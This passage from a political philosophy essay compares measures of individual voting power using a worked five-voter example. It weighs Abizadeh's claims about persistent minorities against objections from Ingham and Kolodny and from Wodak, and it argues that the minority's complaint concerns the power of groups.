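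Suppose voter 1 supports a proposal. If she votes yes, she wins 3–2 with probability p and scores 1, and otherwise she loses. If she votes no, then with probability p voters 2 and 3 vote yes, and she scores 1 for defeating the proposal with voters 4 and 5. With probability 1 − p, all five vote no and she scores 3/5.

If voter 5 votes yes, he joins voters 1, 2 and 3 in a majority of four with probability p, which scores 3/4, and otherwise he loses. If he votes no, he is in a majority of four with probability 1 − p. The expected scores are:

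| | Voting yes | Voting no | With p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | p | 3/5 + 2p/5 | 0.20 and 0.68 |
| Voter 5 | 3p/4 | 3(1 − p)/4 | 0.15 and 0.60 |

Voter 1's yes vote always has the higher expected score. Her no vote does too if 3/5 + 2p/5 > 3/4 − 3p/4, which simplifies to p > 3/23, or about 13 percent. When p is 0.2, voter 1 is in the minority four times out of five. She still has more power than voter 5, whichever way each of them votes, because she has a chance p of being decisive and he has none.

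Abizadeh could object that much of voter 1's advantage comes from a no vote that she does not want to cast. Being able to join the majority is little comfort to a minority. If we count only the votes that people actually cast, as the formula does, voter 1 scores p and voter 5 scores 3(1 − p)/4. At p = 0.2, these scores are 0.2 and 0.6. But this only partly defends the power of numbers, because voter 1 still scores higher when p is between 3/7 and 1/2, although she is in the minority more often than not.

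People are able to do things they would never choose to do, so a voter's power cannot depend on whether she would like to cast the votes open to her. If the objection is that voter 1 can win only by voting against her own wishes, it concerns her success rather than her power.

Abizadeh tries to distinguish the two by defining a persistent minority by its members' place in society, such as their race, language or class, and not by their opinions. According to Ingham and Kolodny, he does so partly to avoid having to compensate libertarians and Bolsheviks for being unpopular. But if backtracking shows that a persistent minority lacks power, it shows the same of the Bolsheviks. Suppose that a million people always vote as the party leaders advise, and 2,000,001 always vote the opposite way. If one of the followers had voted differently, the leaders must have given different advice, and the followers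 would still have lost.

### What the minority's complaint is about

A posteriori power also seems to be the wrong thing to equalise. Swing voters are decisive more often than loyal partisans, and nobody thinks that this wrongs the partisans. Ingham and Kolodny give another example, in which three voters always vote together because of their social background and are equally likely to vote for or against. Each then has a recursive power of 2/3. (Ingham and Kolodny use 1/3 for a unanimous vote, but the conclusion is the same.) If one of them starts to think for himself and votes independently of the other two, his power falls to 1/3 and theirs rises to 5/6. If political equality meant equal power of this kind, he would have a duty-like reason not to think for himself.

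A priori power avoids these problems, but equal a priori power does not guarantee political equality either. In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Wodak (2024) discusses Australia between 1962 and 1983, when First Nations citizens had the right to vote but, unlike everyone else, were not required to enrol. Historians report that legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment and feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters were seen to swing an election. The exemption did not reduce these citizens' ability to affect a result, because it changed only how likely they were to vote.

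Most political philosophers think citizens are political equals if they have equal opportunities for influence. Wodak argues that the Australian case counts against this view, because the exemption made First Nations citizens less equal by reducing their actual influence. On his account, the state must treat every citizen as an equal co-author of the law, so it must not aim to make some people less likely to take part. This would also explain why it is wrong to exempt citizens from the duty by lottery, even though a lottery discriminates against no particular group.

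Wodak's argument about abstention is persuasive, but it does not explain the complaint of people who vote and lose. He assumes that two citizens who both vote contribute equally, even if only one is decisive. On that assumption, the black voters in the plebiscite have as much influence as the white voters. Wodak says that Abizadeh's measure captures why persistently outvoted minorities have less power, but Ingham and Kolodny's objections apply to that claim.

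Ingham and Kolodny suggest that the minority's complaint might instead concern unmet preferences, the policies themselves, or the power of groups. Unmet preferences cannot be the whole complaint, because the Bolsheviks never get what they want either. The policies surely account for most of the complaint. If the white majority changed its mind and voted for equal rights, the worst of the injustice would end, even though every citizen would have the same voting power as before.

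Something would still be wrong, because black citizens would keep their rights only as long as white citizens wanted them to. The problem is the power of groups, since the white voters together can pass or repeal any law and the black voters together can do neither. The correlation that Abizadeh stresses does matter here, because any 1,500,001 citizens could control the plebiscite if they voted together, but most such groups never will, while the white voters always do.

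American law may already protect groups in this way. *One person, one vote* is usually understood as an individual right, but *Weightless Votes* argues that no individual has a coherent interest in the "weight" of a vote, and that the doctrine protects the political power of numerical groups. Wodak (2025), in *Malapportionment*, reads the Supreme Court's principle as a broad one that requires only rough equality. Neither reading requires calculating each citizen's chance of being decisive.

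Treating the complaint as one about groups also helps in choosing a remedy. Giving each black voter slightly more weight would change nothing until the group had enough votes to win. A veto could help the group at once, but only if white supremacy lapsed unless each plebiscite renewed it, since the group could then abolish it by blocking renewal. The veto would be useless if white supremacy stayed in force until a plebiscite repealed it. Federalism, which Abizadeh defends against the charge that it is undemocratic, can give a minority control of a region where it is the majority. That suits French speakers in Quebec much better than a minority spread across the country.
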